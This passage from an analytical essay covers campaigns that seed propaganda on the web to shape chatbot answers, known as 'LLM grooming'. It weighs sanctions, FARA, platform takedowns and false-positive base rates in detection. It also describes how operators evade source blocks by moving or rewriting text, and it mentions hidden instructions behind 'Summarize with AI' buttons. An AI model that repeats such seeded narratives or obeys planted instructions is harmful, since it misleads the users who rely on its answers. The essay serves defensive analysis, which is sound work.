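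The EU sometimes states a purpose. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2026) describes Euromore, a Brussels media platform, as "intended to amplify, recycle, and legitimise" Russian narratives. However, the decision names European audiences, not machines.

In November 2026 the EU added the Social Design Agency and 24 of its employees to the same list. The grounds included cloned news sites, staged physical provocations and Wikipedia-style platforms, according to *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026). The Insider (2026) reports that the decision describes Russia's presidential administration as financing and controlling the agency's campaigns. Neither report lists influencing AI among the grounds, although the agency's leaked plan linked an altered encyclopedia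 to the "training" of AI platforms.

An investigator therefore can't cite these sanctions as official confirmation of LLM grooming. The EU's foreign policy chief has written that models are being "groomed", but that was in a report's foreword, which has no legal effect. People on a sanctions list, by contrast, can challenge the reasons for their listing in court.

### FARA, account removal and the courts

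The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 applies to people who act at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, such as a government, and do certain kinds of work for it in the United States, including public relations and political activities. The law defines political activities as those that a person believes will influence, or intends to influence, US officials or the public on policy. Someone who tries to change a chatbot's answers expects people to read them, so trying to influence people through a chatbot is treated the same as trying to influence them directly.

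Agents registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) must label the material they distribute. Clock Tower X would have had to file its contract even if the contract had never mentioned GPT. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the failure to comply with FARA was wilful, but not that anyone intended to manipulate an AI model.

Social media companies usually remove networks of accounts for how they behave. Meta, for example, looks for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central. The goal helps to distinguish a covert campaign from fans who post the same slogan. But Meta doesn't have to show that the organisers meant to reach a chatbot.

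A court would need proof of Pravda's aim only if the law made that aim part of the offence or claim. US prosecutors must prove each element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claimants must show that their case is more likely true than not. The evidence about Pravda's aim wouldn't clearly meet even the civil standard. Some civil rules don't require intent. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a practice that is likely to mislead consumers without proving that the business meant to mislead them. This rule could apply to companies that hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

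### Accusing the wrong publisher

Ordinary publishers share many features with sites suspected of grooming AI models, such as open robots.txt files and titles phrased as questions. If real campaigns are rare, even a fairly accurate checklist of these features would therefore produce mostly false accusations. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 news sites aim to influence models, and that a checklist catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 80 guilty sites and 495 innocent ones, so only 14% of the flagged sites would be guilty. Anyone who searches the web for such features will face the same problem.

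Tracing a story to its source can lead an investigator to accuse the wrong publisher. In February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels spread a story that Volodymyr Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister by phone that the front was collapsing. DFRLab traced the story to Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, and judged that the call probably never happened. DFRLab didn't establish why the station published the story. The station may have made an honest mistake, and calling it part of a grooming campaign could do lasting damage to a small newsroom.

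When the accused really are propagandists, a false claim about their aims can help them to impress their clients.

Overstatement can also weaken trust in the sound parts of an accusation. The OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* is an AI-written entry in an incident database and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. It describes models' training data as "deliberately manipulated" and their outputs as directly affected. Clock Tower X's contract supports the word "deliberately", but the evidence that training data was manipulated or outputs were directly affected is much weaker. Brad Parscale could truthfully dispute the part about training data, and readers might then doubt the contract too.

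### Missing a real campaign

If a developer misses a manipulation campaign, users may get misleading answers until somebody notices. A developer can quickly block a source from retrieval, but retraining a model is expensive. Tilde used about 1.5 million GPU-hours to train TildeOpen, which is smaller than many commercial models. To be sure of removing a text's influence, a developer might have to repeat most of a training run like that.

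This is a good reason to check data before training, but not in itself a reason to filter aggressively, because restoring legitimate text that a filter removed would also require more training. Developers should also consider whether the text has a substitute. A model loses almost nothing without a Pravda copy of a TASS report, since the original and many other accounts exist. A forum in a small language may have no substitute, so removing it requires better evidence that it is bad.

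### Whether developers should ask about intent

There is a strong argument that developers should ignore intent altogether. A false page misleads a chatbot's users just as much whether its publisher wrote it for chatbots or copied it to fill a quota. If Alyukov and colleagues are right about data voids, removing one network would leave the void for another unreliable site to fill. A developer who checks whether a source is reliable, and whether better ones exist, can deal with all of these pages. Investigating motives can take months and still not establish intent.

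The strongest reason to establish an operator's purpose is that it predicts how they will respond to countermeasures. Someone who wants chatbots to cite their pages may test the answers, notice a block, and move the text to new domains or rewrite it to get past deduplication, so a developer has to keep watching them. Someone who copies news to satisfy a client will probably do nothing, so blocking them once should be enough.

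Operators adapt to some restrictions. By the time the EU listed Euromore in April 2026, the platform had apparently cleared its old website and was relaying RT and Sputnik under a new name. But the new name and RT's mirror site also help keep human readers, so an operator can evade a list of domains without any interest in AI. TigerWeb's sites were still publishing seven months after the EU listed the company, but this is weaker evidence because automated software would keep publishing anyway.

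An operator's intent matters most when only someone monitoring chatbots would notice a countermeasure. If a chatbot stops using a site, the site keeps its Google ranking and loses few readers, so an operator who cares only about ranking and readership has little reason to react. Developers can prepare whether or not the operator is targeting chatbots, by excluding a source for its quality or origin and then checking whether the same text reappears at new addresses. That check takes little effort and doesn't require accusing anyone, so even a modest chance that the operator is monitoring chatbots justifies it.
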